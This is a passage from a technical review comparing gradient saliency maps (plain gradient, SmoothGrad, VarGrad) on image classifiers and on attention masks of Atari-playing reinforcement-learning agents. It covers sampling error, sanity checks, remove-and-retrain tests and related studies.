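- SmoothGrad² receives the share exp(−σ²k²)
- VarGrad receives the share 1 − exp(−σ²k²)

When the noise level σ is 10% of the pixel range, a wave in the gradient that repeats once over that range goes 67% to SmoothGrad and 33% to VarGrad. A wave that repeats ten times goes almost entirely to VarGrad. Raising the noise level makes a SmoothGrad map smoother by removing slower waves as well, but it moves those waves into the VarGrad map.

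### How precise is the variance?

Estimating a variance takes more samples than many users of VarGrad draw. If the gradients at a pixel follow a normal distribution, the relative standard error of the variance estimate from n samples is √(2/(n − 1)). Hooker and colleagues used 15 samples, which gives an error of 38%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 200 samples.

The error also depends on how often the gradient takes extreme values. The pixel in the four-case comparison shows how far it can depart from the normal case:

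| Samples n | Normally distributed gradients | Unit active in 50% of copies | Active in 10% | Active in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32% | 7% | 60% | 220% |
| 50 | 20% | 3% | 38% | 139% |
| 100 | 14% | 1% | 27% | 99% |
| 400 | 7% | 0.4% | 13% | 49% |

A gate that is open in 1% of cases stays shut in all 50 copies about 61% of the time, which leaves the pixel black. If the gate opens once, the variance estimate is about twice the true value. The same pixel can therefore appear or vanish with a new set of random draws.

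Outliers distort a variance more than a mean. If one copy in 20 returns a derivative 100 times the usual size, as might happen in Yang and colleagues' agent, it adds 5 times the usual derivative to SmoothGrad but about 475 times the square of the usual derivative to VarGrad. After rescaling, that one copy could determine the whole heatmap. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the gradients, would resist such outliers but would also miss gates that rarely switch.

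These errors can form a bright patch that resembles an object, because all the pixels under one 8×8 filter in the first layer depend on the same gate. If that gate happens to open in too many of the copies, VarGrad overestimates the variance for all those pixels.

### High variance on an attention mask

A pixel is bright on an attention mask's VarGrad map when its influence on the target changes under the noise. In a ReLU network, this means that the image lies near a point where the mask's sensitivity to that pixel jumps. If a single unit has weights w and is active in a share p of the noisy copies, VarGrad at pixel i is wᵢ² × p(1 − p). Noise in any pixel under the filter can switch the unit, so pixel i itself need not cause the jump.

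The choice of target scalar determines which gradient changes VarGrad measures. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) points out that the class scores of a ReLU network are linear at any given image, and so computes its second derivatives from a loss that includes softmax. The softmax or sigmoid in an attention mask likewise adds curvature, even when no gate switches. In Yang and colleagues' agent, the ELU and the rescaling of the feature lists also add some curvature before the scores.

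The earlier toy network, with four pixels and two mask cells, shows the difference. Its two ReLU inputs are 3 and 1, so noise with σ = 0.1 practically never turns either ReLU off. The gradients of both scores are therefore constant, so VarGrad for either score is zero at every pixel. If the target is the first mask cell instead, VarGrad is about 0.0002 for pixels 1, 2 and 4 and zero for pixel 3. After rescaling, this heatmap is the same as that of the cell's absolute plain gradient, although the two methods are supposedly independent.

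With two cells, the leading term also contains the factor (1 − 2a)², where a is the cell's weight. The term is zero at a = 0.5, where the weight changes fastest with the cell's score, and tiny near 0 and 1, where the mask has saturated. VarGrad is largest for weights of about 0.21 and 0.79. An object whose cell already has 99.99% of the weight therefore barely shows up in a VarGrad heatmap, just as it barely shows up in a plain gradient heatmap.

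Taking the largest score as the target, as Yang and colleagues do, also adds variance. If two distant cells each rank first in half of the noisy copies, the gradient jumps between their windows. A pixel whose derivative is always 1 when the cell whose window contains it ranks first, and 0 when the other cell does, has a variance of 0.25. Both windows then light up because the cells are nearly tied. Fixing the target cell, as for SmoothGrad, prevents this.

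Flat backgrounds could be a bigger problem on Atari screens, because units that respond to contrast may be near their switching point there. Noise then activates such a unit in about half of the copies, so p(1 − p) is close to its maximum of 0.25. The small ball discussed under SmoothGrad adds 0.06 to the output of an evenly weighted filter, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. This raises p from 0.5 to 0.73 and lowers p(1 − p) to 0.20, so the ball would appear slightly darker than the empty background. A filter that responded strongly to the ball would make it darker still. If the units had a clearly negative bias (the constant a unit adds to its filter's output), they would stay off on the background, and the ball would appear brighter instead. The program can check which case applies to a given agent by recording, during the forward passes, how often each first-layer unit is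 active on the background and on the ball.

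## Tests of the three methods on image classifiers

Most measured comparisons of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and VarGrad use image classifiers. Researchers test the heatmaps for properties that a correct heatmap should have, because nobody knows which pixels a classifier relies on. A correct heatmap should change when the network's weights change, and its brightest pixels should carry more information than the others.

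### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues introduced VarGrad in a study of the first property. If a heatmap looks the same after random numbers have replaced the learned weights, it can't reveal anything about what the network learned. They tested Inception v3 and two small networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They randomised the layers either cumulatively from the output downwards, or one at a time with the rest left intact. For 200 images per collection, they compared the heatmaps before and after randomisation using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

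The researchers concluded that random networks produce heatmaps similar to those of trained ones. The plain gradient's heatmaps changed the most as the randomisation reached the lower layers, but their correlation with the trained network's heatmaps stayed fairly high through the middle of Inception v3.

In a short reply, *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) blamed two choices in the analysis. The first was taking absolute values before comparing the maps, which hides any change of sign. The second concerned Integrated Gradients, which always gives a black pixel the value zero when it starts from a black image. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so any two of these maps agree on most pixels whatever the weights. Even two random maps that share zeros at only half their pixels have a rank correlation above 0.8.

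Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images, using only Integrated Gradients. With the signs kept, the correlation dropped to zero. With absolute values and the black pixels excluded, it levelled off at about 0.4, the same correlation produced by multiplying one digit by two sets of random numbers. Whether the signs are kept also matters for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but black pixels matter less, since neither method automatically gives them a value of zero.

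The longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, responds to this objection by reporting correlations with and without absolute values, and two measures of visual similarity. It confirms that the signed correlation for Integrated Gradients disappears almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. But the outline of a bird remains visible after several more blocks are randomized, so a viewer could still mistake a random network for a trained one. The objection is right about the signed correlation, but it doesn't help most people, who look at heatmaps of absolute values.

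The evidence on the three methods is uneven:

- The plain gradient passes.
- SmoothGrad does well in a related test, in which Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised over 95% of them. Its heatmaps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, as did the plain gradient's.
- VarGrad appears in appendix plots for MNIST, but the paper lists it neither among the methods that pass nor among those that fail. It would fail on a linear classifier, where its map is blank whatever the weights.

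*Sanity Checks* also explains why the heatmap of a network with random weights can look convincing. In a network with one 3×3 convolution, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. These are all in the same state across a flat area, so the gradient is constant there, but the pattern changes at an edge, and the gradient changes with it. On a game screen with a flat background, the outlines of objects may therefore stand out in the heatmap even if the agent has learned nothing.

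Later work supports the result for the plain gradient but casts doubt on the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves backpropagation unmodified responds to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient passed on these pictures, and so did guided backpropagation, which blocks negative signals at every ReLU and had failed the original test. In a picture with a single object, the heatmaps of a trained and a random network may both highlight that object because there is nothing else to highlight.

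### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tested the second property with a procedure they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image, and rank the pixels of each image by it.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
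4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the more information the removed pixels held.

Without retraining, a network may fail on images with missing pixels because it has never seen such gaps, even if the remaining pixels hold enough information. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there.

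The procedure was repeated on two more datasets, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy in per cent. The edge filter is a control that finds outlines without using the network.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, 10% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food 101, 10% removed | Food 101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.1 | 38.1 | 80.7 | 68.4 |
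| Edge filter | 59.7 | 44.3 | 81.2 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 62.1 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.4 | 65.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 42.9 | 12.4 | 79.3 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 41.7 | 9.2 | 79.6 | 15.7 |

Accuracy is 66.7% on Birdsnap and 84.5% on Food 101 with nothing removed. On ImageNet with 90% removed, accuracy is 66.8% for the plain gradient, 11.1% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.4% for VarGrad, compared with 63.5% for the random ranking.

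VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared performed best in this study. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking and worse than a single gradient. The study is often misreported as finding that SmoothGrad and VarGrad were the best methods. Klein and colleagues also fail to distinguish SmoothGrad from its squared form when they cite the study as showing that adding either SmoothGrad or VarGrad can generally improve results. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) avoids this confusion by treating the squared forms as separate variants.

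### Why SmoothGrad lost

SmoothGrad performed very badly. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, so the 10% it ranked lowest must have contained almost all the information a new network needed.

The likely reason is that the ranking used signed values. The top of such a ranking holds the pixels with the largest positive gradients, the bottom holds those with the largest negative gradients, and the pixels that hardly matter are in the middle. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest. The results fit this explanation:

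| Pixels kept | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad's top 10% | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad's bottom 10% | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| A random 10% (two runs of the experiment) | 37.2 and 38.1 | 68.1 and 68.4 |

The pixels at the top and bottom of the ranking are equally informative, and far more informative than a random sample. A more accurate SmoothGrad estimate of the signed gradient puts important pixels at the bottom more reliably, and so scores worse. This would also explain why SmoothGrad did worse than the noisier plain gradient.

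A heatmap of absolute values doesn't have this problem. Hooker and colleagues point out that squaring a single gradient ranks pixels in the same order as taking its absolute value, and they found that squaring made the plain gradient slightly better than random. They report no such test for SmoothGrad's mean, so ROAR doesn't show that the usual SmoothGrad heatmap is worse than random.

Averaging squared gradients does work better than using a single squared gradient. Part of this advantage may be statistical, since the average of 15 squared gradients is far less noisy than a single one.

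### What ROAR leaves open

The main criticism of ROAR, made in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), is that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as an extra clue. If the remaining pixels trace the outline of a bird, the network might recognise the species from the outline alone. This leak raises the accuracy, so it makes a good heatmap look worse than it is. It might explain part of SmoothGrad's result, but it can't explain VarGrad's success, because VarGrad's accuracy would be even lower without the leak. Training a network on only the pattern of missing pixels, with no colours, would measure the leak.

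ROAR may also favour heatmaps with large connected patches. A new network can fill in an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing head or wing. This would benefit VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which tended to mark whole objects. Removing a whole object destroys much of the information in a photograph, so accuracy can fall even if the original network didn't rely on every pixel in the patch.

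More generally, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which can differ from what the original network used. Suppose the original recognises a bird by its beak but could identify it equally well by its feet. A correct heatmap marks the beak, but removing the beak has little effect on accuracy because the new network learns to use the feet. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and remove several different fractions of the pixels, partly to detect it.

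### Benchmarks since 2024

A broader study by Klein and colleagues in 2024 compared 17 heatmap methods using 20 scores measuring faithfulness (whether the map reflects the network's behaviour), robustness (whether it stays stable under small changes) and complexity (whether it concentrates on few pixels). On images, the plain gradient's median rank for faithfulness was 11th of 17. Its rank ranged from 6th to 15th depending on the score, so a study with only one or two scores could have made it look good or bad.

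One evaluation tested SmoothGrad and VarGrad as additions to five other methods, including Integrated Gradients, but not to the plain gradient. Neither substantially improved faithfulness or robustness, and only SmoothGrad notably reduced complexity. For Integrated Gradients, the average faithfulness score was 0.390 without either addition, 0.394 with SmoothGrad and 0.384 with VarGrad. DeepLIFT's average changed most, falling from 0.422 to about 0.35 with either addition, mostly because of one of the ten scores in the average.

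This doesn't directly contradict ROAR, because only one of the five base methods, Integrated Gradients, was also tested there, and none of the faithfulness scores involves retraining. Klein and colleagues also distrust the complexity scores, which are computed pixel by pixel, so a few scattered dots count as simpler than one compact patch.

The results for SmoothGrad are more favourable in *Playing the network backward* (2026), which compares it directly with the plain gradient. With 50 samples and noise at 15% of the pixel range, SmoothGrad raised the score in the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point falls on the object, from 0.556 to 0.789. In a pixel-flipping test, which alters pixels in order of importance without retraining, it improved the score from 5.91 to 5.17 (lower is better). The reported uncertainty intervals don't overlap in either case. SmoothGrad also cut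 a measure of how much the heatmap changes in the worst case by about half, from 1.448 to 0.735, but this is weaker evidence of quality because averaging over noise makes a map more stable whether or not it is right.

Localisation scores can mislead because a network may rely on the background, and they can also saturate. Nishankar and colleagues, whose 2026 benchmark includes all three methods, found that one family of methods did best when they scored heatmaps against boxes drawn around objects. When they scored against the objects' exact outlines instead, they found that much of this lead came from the loose fit of the boxes. They also found that a common faithfulness score barely differed between methods.

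The two large benchmarks gave different results on whether rankings of methods transfer between networks. Klein and colleagues found that rankings hold across architectures with a few exceptions, while Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. Neither included a network as shallow as the standard Atari one, so neither gives a ranking of the three methods that one could simply adopt for a game-playing agent.

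### Adapting the tests to an attention mask

Weight randomisation needs only a target scalar, not a class label, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) has applied it outside plain classification. For Yang and colleagues' agent, the cascade should start at the layers that compute the attention scores. The layers that compute the Q-values come after the mask, so randomising them doesn't change the mask's heatmap. Someone who started there, as the classifier version of the test prescribes, would see a correlation of 1 and might wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

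Shared zeros also inflate the rank correlation between heatmaps here. The heatmap of one attention score is zero outside the cell's window, so 82% of the pixels in a frame are zero whatever the weights are. Even if the absolute values inside the window are unrelated, the rank correlation over the whole frame is about 0.99. Keeping the signs solves this for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but not for VarGrad, which has no negative values. The comparison should therefore use only the pixels inside the window and keep the same target cell throughout.

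Even then, zero may not be the right baseline, because the middle of the window tends to be brighter in any network. A pixel there influences the cell through many more filter positions than a pixel in the corner does. Comparing the heatmaps of two agents with different random weights would show how much similarity comes from the architecture alone.

The shuffled-label test has no close equivalent for game-playing agents. An agent trained on random rewards would play differently and see different frames, and it would have no fixed set of answers to memorise.

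ROAR is harder to adapt because removing pixels can change the state of the game. Replacing the ball in Breakout with background, for example, produces an ordinary frame in which the ball is out of play. If the mask then shifts, that may be a correct response to the new state. Retraining the agent on altered frames is also a problem, because its new choices lead to different frames from those the original agent saw.

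A more manageable version would use a fixed recording of the original agent's games. One would remove the top-ranked pixels from each frame, train a new network to predict the original mask from what remains, and measure its prediction error. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) similarly does without classes, adapting a removal test to weather forecasts, where the output is a field of numbers.

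The leak through the holes would be severe here if the target is the largest attention score, because every top-ranked pixel lies inside the highest-scoring cell's window. The new network could identify that cell from the position of the hole. The random control would have to remove the same number of pixels from the same window. Any difference in error would then depend on which pixels within the window the heatmap ranked highest.

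## The three heatmaps on Atari agents

The most direct evidence about the three methods on an attention mask comes from a 2019 AI Safety Camp project. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues drew plain gradient, SmoothGrad and VarGrad maps for the attention layer of a game-playing agent and compared them by eye.

### The AI Safety Camp comparison

The team rebuilt Yang and colleagues' agent but trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly instead of learning Q-values. They used PPO because their software library had no full version of Rainbow. They trained agents on six Atari games for 10 million frames each, some with a penalty on diffuse masks and some without, and drew the three heatmaps for the attention layer trained without the penalty.

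SmoothGrad and VarGrad gave sharper maps than the plain gradient. But the team found that this advantage "quickly diminishes when more samples are used" and concluded that much of the visible structure came from sampling noise.

Their write-up does not give the target scalar, the noise level σ, the number of samples n or any measure of sharpness. The pictures serve only to illustrate an argument that flat heatmaps cannot show how an agent relates one object to another, and the team then proposes a different display. They therefore had little reason to search for the settings that suit each method best.

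The most serious gap is that the write-up doesn't say which scalar the team differentiated. The team treats the mask as a probability distribution, which suggests a softmax. Softmax weights always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. If the program differentiated that sum, as TensorFlow does by default, all three heatmaps would show only rescaled rounding error. The team may well have chosen a sensible target, but the write-up doesn't rule out this mistake.

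Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison can start from the code released with *Free-Lunch Saliency*, whose experiments include a PPO-trained version of Yang and colleagues' agent. BeamRider would be a poor choice of game. None of the AI Safety Camp agents learned to play it well, which the team attributed to the short training. But in *Free-Lunch Saliency*, the PPO version averaged only 583 points after 50 million training steps, compared with 6,949 for the standard network without the attention module.

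### What fading detail can mean

The team's inference is correct but limited. Sampling noise in a SmoothGrad map shrinks as 1/√n, while the agent's response to the frame doesn't depend on n. So detail that disappears as n grows cannot be a property of the agent. The remaining map isn't necessarily empty or wrong, because the correct map may be diffuse.

A diffuse heatmap is plausible for this mask because the windows of its cells overlap heavily. The team also describes unregularised attention layers as often showing "diffuse, population-encoded activity". If dozens of cells have similar weights, pixels all over the screen influence the mask, and a correct heatmap is broad and grey. Repeating the comparison on an agent trained with the penalty would be more informative, since a mask with only a few peaks could produce a compact heatmap.

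The conclusion also depends on the brightness scale. On a fixed scale, a map of pure sampling noise gets darker as n grows. If the program instead rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, pure noise looks about as speckled at n = 400 as at n = 50. Fading detail in rescaled maps could therefore mean that a broad signal is becoming visible through the noise, rather than that the map is empty. In the write-up, the team doesn't state which scale it used.

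Rare large gradients are another possible cause, especially for VarGrad. If the noise opens each of many ReLU gates in only 1% of copies, about 18% of the gates have opened at least once after 20 copies, and the VarGrad map shows scattered bright patches. After 400 copies the share is 98%, and the map is evenly bright. The even map is correct because all the gates contribute the same variance, so the patches at 20 copies only show which gates happened to open.

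### Correlating maps from independent draws

A simple check can separate sampling noise from a true but diffuse answer. For a SmoothGrad map, it works as follows:

1. Fix the frame, the target scalar and the noise level σ.
2. Compute two maps, each from its own n noisy copies, with different random seeds.
3. Keep the signs and correlate the two maps pixel by pixel.
4. Take absolute values and record how concentrated each map is, for example as the share of total brightness in the brightest 5% of pixels.
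5. Repeat with larger n.

The two maps have the agent's response in common but not the sampling noise. If V is the variance of the fully converged map across its pixels, and s is the standard deviation of single gradients at one pixel across the noisy copies, then

expected correlation ≈ V / (V + s²/n)

The correlation stays near zero if there is nothing to converge to and approaches 1 otherwise. It doesn't depend on whether the signal is compact or spread out, so step 4 is also necessary.

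The following table uses invented numbers for a window of 1,296 pixels with normally distributed noise and s = 1. In the empty case, the converged map is zero everywhere. In the diffuse case, it is 0.2 at half the pixels and −0.2 at the other half, so the heatmap of absolute values converges to an even grey. In the compact case, it is 2 at 13 pixels and zero elsewhere. V is about 0.04 in the diffuse and compact cases, so the correlation in both is n/(n + 25).

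| Copies per map (n) | Correlation, empty | Correlation, diffuse or compact | Brightest 5%, empty | Brightest 5%, diffuse | Brightest 5%, compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.29 | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| 25 | 0 | 0.50 | 15% | 13% | 22% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.80 | 15% | 10% | 30% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.94 | 15% | 8% | 42% |

At n = 10, the empty and diffuse maps are almost equally concentrated, and a viewer could not tell them apart. With more copies, only the diffuse map loses its sharpness, as the AI Safety Camp maps did, and its correlation rises towards 1. If the real maps faded in the same way but their correlation stayed near zero, sampling noise with a few extreme gradients at small n would be the better explanation.

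The formula also gives the number of copies needed per map. If two maps from 20 copies each have a correlation of 0.4, then s²/V is 30, and reaching a correlation of 0.9 takes 270 copies per map. A program can keep running totals and record the correlation at several values of n, so the whole check takes about as much computation as the largest n alone.

Step 3 has to be done before taking absolute values. Without signs, even two maps of pure noise would correlate, because both are zero outside the cell's window. VarGrad maps never have signs, so they need the same precautions as in the weight randomisation test: a comparison restricted to the window, and a baseline from agents with random weights.

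The correlation between a single pair of maps can also mislead. Pixels under the same filter share gates, so their noise is related, which makes chance correlations larger. Their standard deviation would be about 0.03 if the noise were independent at all 1,296 pixels, but about 0.22 if the window behaved like only 20 independent patches. Averaging over several pairs and frames is therefore safer.

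A high correlation shows that the map is repeatable, but a repeatable map can still be wrong. The plain gradient is perfectly repeatable because it involves no random draws, yet its speckle may change completely in the next frame.

### The plain gradient on other agents

*Free-Lunch Saliency* calls the Jacobian of the attention activations "extremely noisy", based only on an impression. The paper describes the Jacobian as more mathematically sound than enlarging the mask, but draws receptive fields weighted by attention instead. It scores these heatmaps against recordings of where human players looked. It reports no such score for the Jacobian, so we don't know how well the Jacobian's map matches human gaze despite the noise.

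Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same problem in a wider range of agents. They drew heatmaps on Breakout and Seaquest for a variant of DQN, an agent with attention and a recurrent memory, and two versions of A3C, which learns action probabilities. The plain gradient was noisy for every type of agent, and the noise often mixed with the features that mattered. They took gradients of outputs such as Q-values, so the attention module cannot be the only source of the noise.

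They too judged the heatmaps by eye and did not test SmoothGrad or VarGrad. They called a highlight stable if it appeared on most frames of a video, and unstable if it appeared on only one in every four or five frames, or fewer. Guided backpropagation was the best of their six methods by this standard.

Stability is weak evidence here, because guided backpropagation had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Rosynski and colleagues reject this criticism for agents. In one agent, guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the part of the network that estimates the value of a situation, which led them to two programming errors. The agent was still scoring well, so its rewards would not have revealed the errors. The maps therefore depended on the network to some extent, but they did not repeat the randomisation test on their agents.

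Their most useful finding for heatmap videos was that rescaling the brightness of guided backpropagation maps separately for each frame made the highlights flash. Using one scale for the whole video made the transitions smoother and kept weak frames dim. Some of the flicker in a video of plain gradients may also come from per-frame rescaling, and a single scale would remove that part without extra passes.

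### Deleting pixels while the agent plays

Helmboldt (2022), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visual judgement with a deletion test. He trained two Breakout agents with double DQN, which scored 380 and 38 points. Their training differed only in that the stronger agent received an end-of-game signal whenever it lost a life.

At each step, the program computed a heatmap, blacked out the input pixels where the heatmap was brightest and let the agent choose its action from the altered input. The agent played one full episode for each deletion percentage, up to 10% of the pixels. Helmboldt then looked for the smallest percentage that brought the score below 5% of normal. For the stronger agent, that is about the level of random play.

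| Method | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | Not reached (lowest score 55% of normal) | Not reached (lowest score 13% of normal) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The plain gradient did well for a method with a reputation for noise. In many frames, about 106 pixels, or 1.5% of the 84×84 map, included the ball. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network instead of derivatives, needed only about 35 pixels for the stronger agent.

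SmoothGrad's failure is harder to interpret. In the example frames, it mostly selected pixels in the empty area below the bricks. These were already black, so deleting them changed nothing. Helmboldt suggests that the noise filled this area with specks, the agent responded to them, and the averaged gradient then highlighted the area.

But it makes sense for an agent to be sensitive to the empty area, because a bright spot there is normally the ball. A correct gradient map could therefore be bright wherever a ball might appear. The deletion test doesn't measure this sensitivity, since it can only make those pixels black. Drawing a false ball where the heatmap is bright and where it is dark would test it properly. A random ranking would also help as a control, but none of the eight methods in the evaluation provides one.

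The two methods also differentiate different quantities. According to the pseudocode, the plain gradient method differentiates the Q-value of the chosen action, while SmoothGrad differentiates a loss. This loss compares the Q-values on the noisy copy with a list that keeps the chosen action's original Q-value and sets the others to zero.

Suppose the four Q-values are 5.0, 4.8, 4.9 and 4.7, and the noise barely changes them. With a squared-error loss, the gradients of the four Q-values have weights of about 0, 9.6, 9.8 and 9.4, so the chosen action contributes almost nothing to its own heatmap. The effect may be small if all four Q-values depend on the same pixels, but it makes the comparison unfair.

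The program also takes absolute values before averaging, so the noise doesn't cancel out. The result is stronger evidence against this program than against SmoothGrad in general.

The results are also uncertain because each setting was run for only one episode. With some SmoothGrad deletions, the weaker agent doubled its normal score. Helmboldt suspects that the altered frames made a poorly trained agent play better by accident. Running several episodes per setting would show whether such peaks are due to chance.

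### Adding up brightness over objects

Noisy heatmaps can still be informative when summed over whole objects and many frames. Beylier, Selder and colleagues do this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They label the pixels of each object in 50 frames, add up the heatmap's brightness on each object and track the totals through training. Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, but they repeat key results with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (20 copies, σ = 0.1) and perturbation maps, which measure the effect of blurring part of the image.

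These agents have no attention mask. The heatmaps instead use the derivatives of the 512 units in the last hidden layer with respect to the pixels. The formula doesn't show how the 512 derivatives at each pixel combine into one brightness value. The method is similar to the one for mask heatmaps, and the description of the target there has the same gap.

In Breakout, the main method assigned about 60% of the total attribution to the bricks for agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, a variant that predicts a range of possible returns. For agents trained with PPO or A2C, which learn action probabilities, the bricks received about 20%. All three alternative methods, applied to five agents per algorithm, reproduced the DQN and QR-DQN agents' strong preference for the bricks.

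Beylier and colleagues also checked this finding without heatmaps. When they recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on any agent. This is better evidence that gradient maps are useful than any of the comparisons by eye, although it concerns object totals and gives little evidence about individual pixels.

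A second experiment looks less favourable. It used a custom version of Pong, with 50 agents for each of three sets of rules. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps all put more than 60% of their brightness on the background, while layer-wise relevance propagation put more on the objects than they did. But the background fills most of a Pong screen, so even an uninformative map would put much of its brightness there. If objects covered 5% of the pixels and received 35% of the brightness, the average object pixel would still be about ten times as bright as the average background pixel.

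For PPO and A2C agents, SmoothGrad also gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did. The authors suggest that brightness from the ball or the score display spreads into the bricks and that averaging amplifies it. Sampling noise could also contribute, because the profile sums absolute values, so objects with more pixels accumulate more noise. Repeating the measurement with 80 copies would halve the sampling noise. If the bricks kept their extra weight, something other than sampling noise would have to be the cause.

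None of these studies of other agents includes VarGrad, so the AI Safety Camp pictures remain the main evidence about VarGrad on agents. Recent work on agents often uses the plain gradient. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) differentiates a value estimate, keeps only the top-ranked pixels and uses the result to guide training. *STAR* (2026) applies gradients to robots that act on camera images and written instructions, and measures how much of the gradient falls on the object of the task. Without the paper's proposed correction, the gradient was often weak on that object or spread over the robot and the background, so dispersed gradients are not limited to Atari's small grey screens.

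### Why agents may be harder than classifiers

Small objects are the most obvious difficulty. The ball in Breakout covers about two pixels of the agent's input, so a single speck of noise can look like a ball. A gazelle in a photograph may cover thousands of pixels, and a viewer can recognise its outline even if many of them are wrong. This argument rests only on pixel counts, and none of the studies of agents tests it directly.

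Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their version of Pong and left the paddles unchanged. The ball then received substantially more of the heatmap's brightness, even in untrained networks, so part of the increase came from the heatmap method. The agents also learned in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million, and needed about 5 million when all the objects were smaller. The experiment used only three agents per setting, and its heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, so it doesn't show how much noisier gradients become for small objects.

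Higher resolution might help, but perhaps not with every network. Trumpp and colleagues drew gradient-based masks for agents at several resolutions. As resolution increased, the masks for the chosen action became more selective in Impoola, a variant of the Impala network, but stayed diffuse in Impala itself. To explain this measured difference, they conjecture that blurring hides small objects at low resolution, and that an architecture must also be able to use the extra detail.

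An Atari agent's input also differs from a photograph because it stacks four frames. Using guided backpropagation on one Breakout agent, Rosynski and colleagues saw gradients of opposite sign around the ball's earlier and current positions. A network that detects motion by subtracting one frame from another would produce this pattern. Because the signs are opposite, adding the signed maps of the four frames can erase the ball. Whether stacking also makes the maps noisier is an open question. One could test this by training agents on one frame and on four in a game that doesn't depend on motion, and comparing how quickly their independent maps come to agree.

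Decisions in games also depend on relations between objects. In Pong, the ball's height matters mainly relative to the paddle's. Nikulin, Kosch and colleagues argue that a heatmap cannot show whether the network has detected such a relation, and Beylier and colleagues warn that totals per object may hide distances and velocities.

As a toy example, let b be the value of a pixel on the ball and p the value of a pixel on the paddle, both equal to 1. The targets b + p, b − p and b × p all have absolute gradients of (1, 1), so their heatmaps are identical. Keeping the signs distinguishes b − p, whose gradient is (1, −1). VarGrad distinguishes b × p, because it is zero for the other two targets. In a full frame, however, VarGrad would only make both pixels bright, without showing that they interact with each other rather than with other pixels.

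### Testing the story behind a heatmap

People usually draw heatmaps of agents to support claims about what the agent has learned. Atrey and colleagues looked at 90 papers and found 46 claims based on such heatmaps, in 11 of the papers. All 46 relied on bright areas as a sign of the agent's focus, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence, and none of those three was among the 21 claims based on plain gradient maps.

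Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims, stating which objects are salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change the game and see whether the prediction holds. Atrey and colleagues make these changes in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that allows direct changes to the game's state. The game itself could draw the altered frames, unlike images altered with noise or grey patches.

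Their main example is the tunnel in Breakout. Skilled agents often open a gap at one side of the bricks, so that the ball bounces around behind the wall and scores many points. Heatmaps can be bright around this gap, which people often interpret as a sign that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks to put the tunnel on the other side, and in another test mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The brightness did not move with the tunnel in either test. The pattern also did not hold when they shifted the bricks sideways.

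This refutes the general claim that the agent recognises a tunnel wherever it appears, but the agent may still have learned to aim at the one place where its own play usually creates a tunnel. A noisy heatmap could also change between two frames while the agent's behaviour stayed the same. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter has to record the paddle's movements as well as the heatmap.

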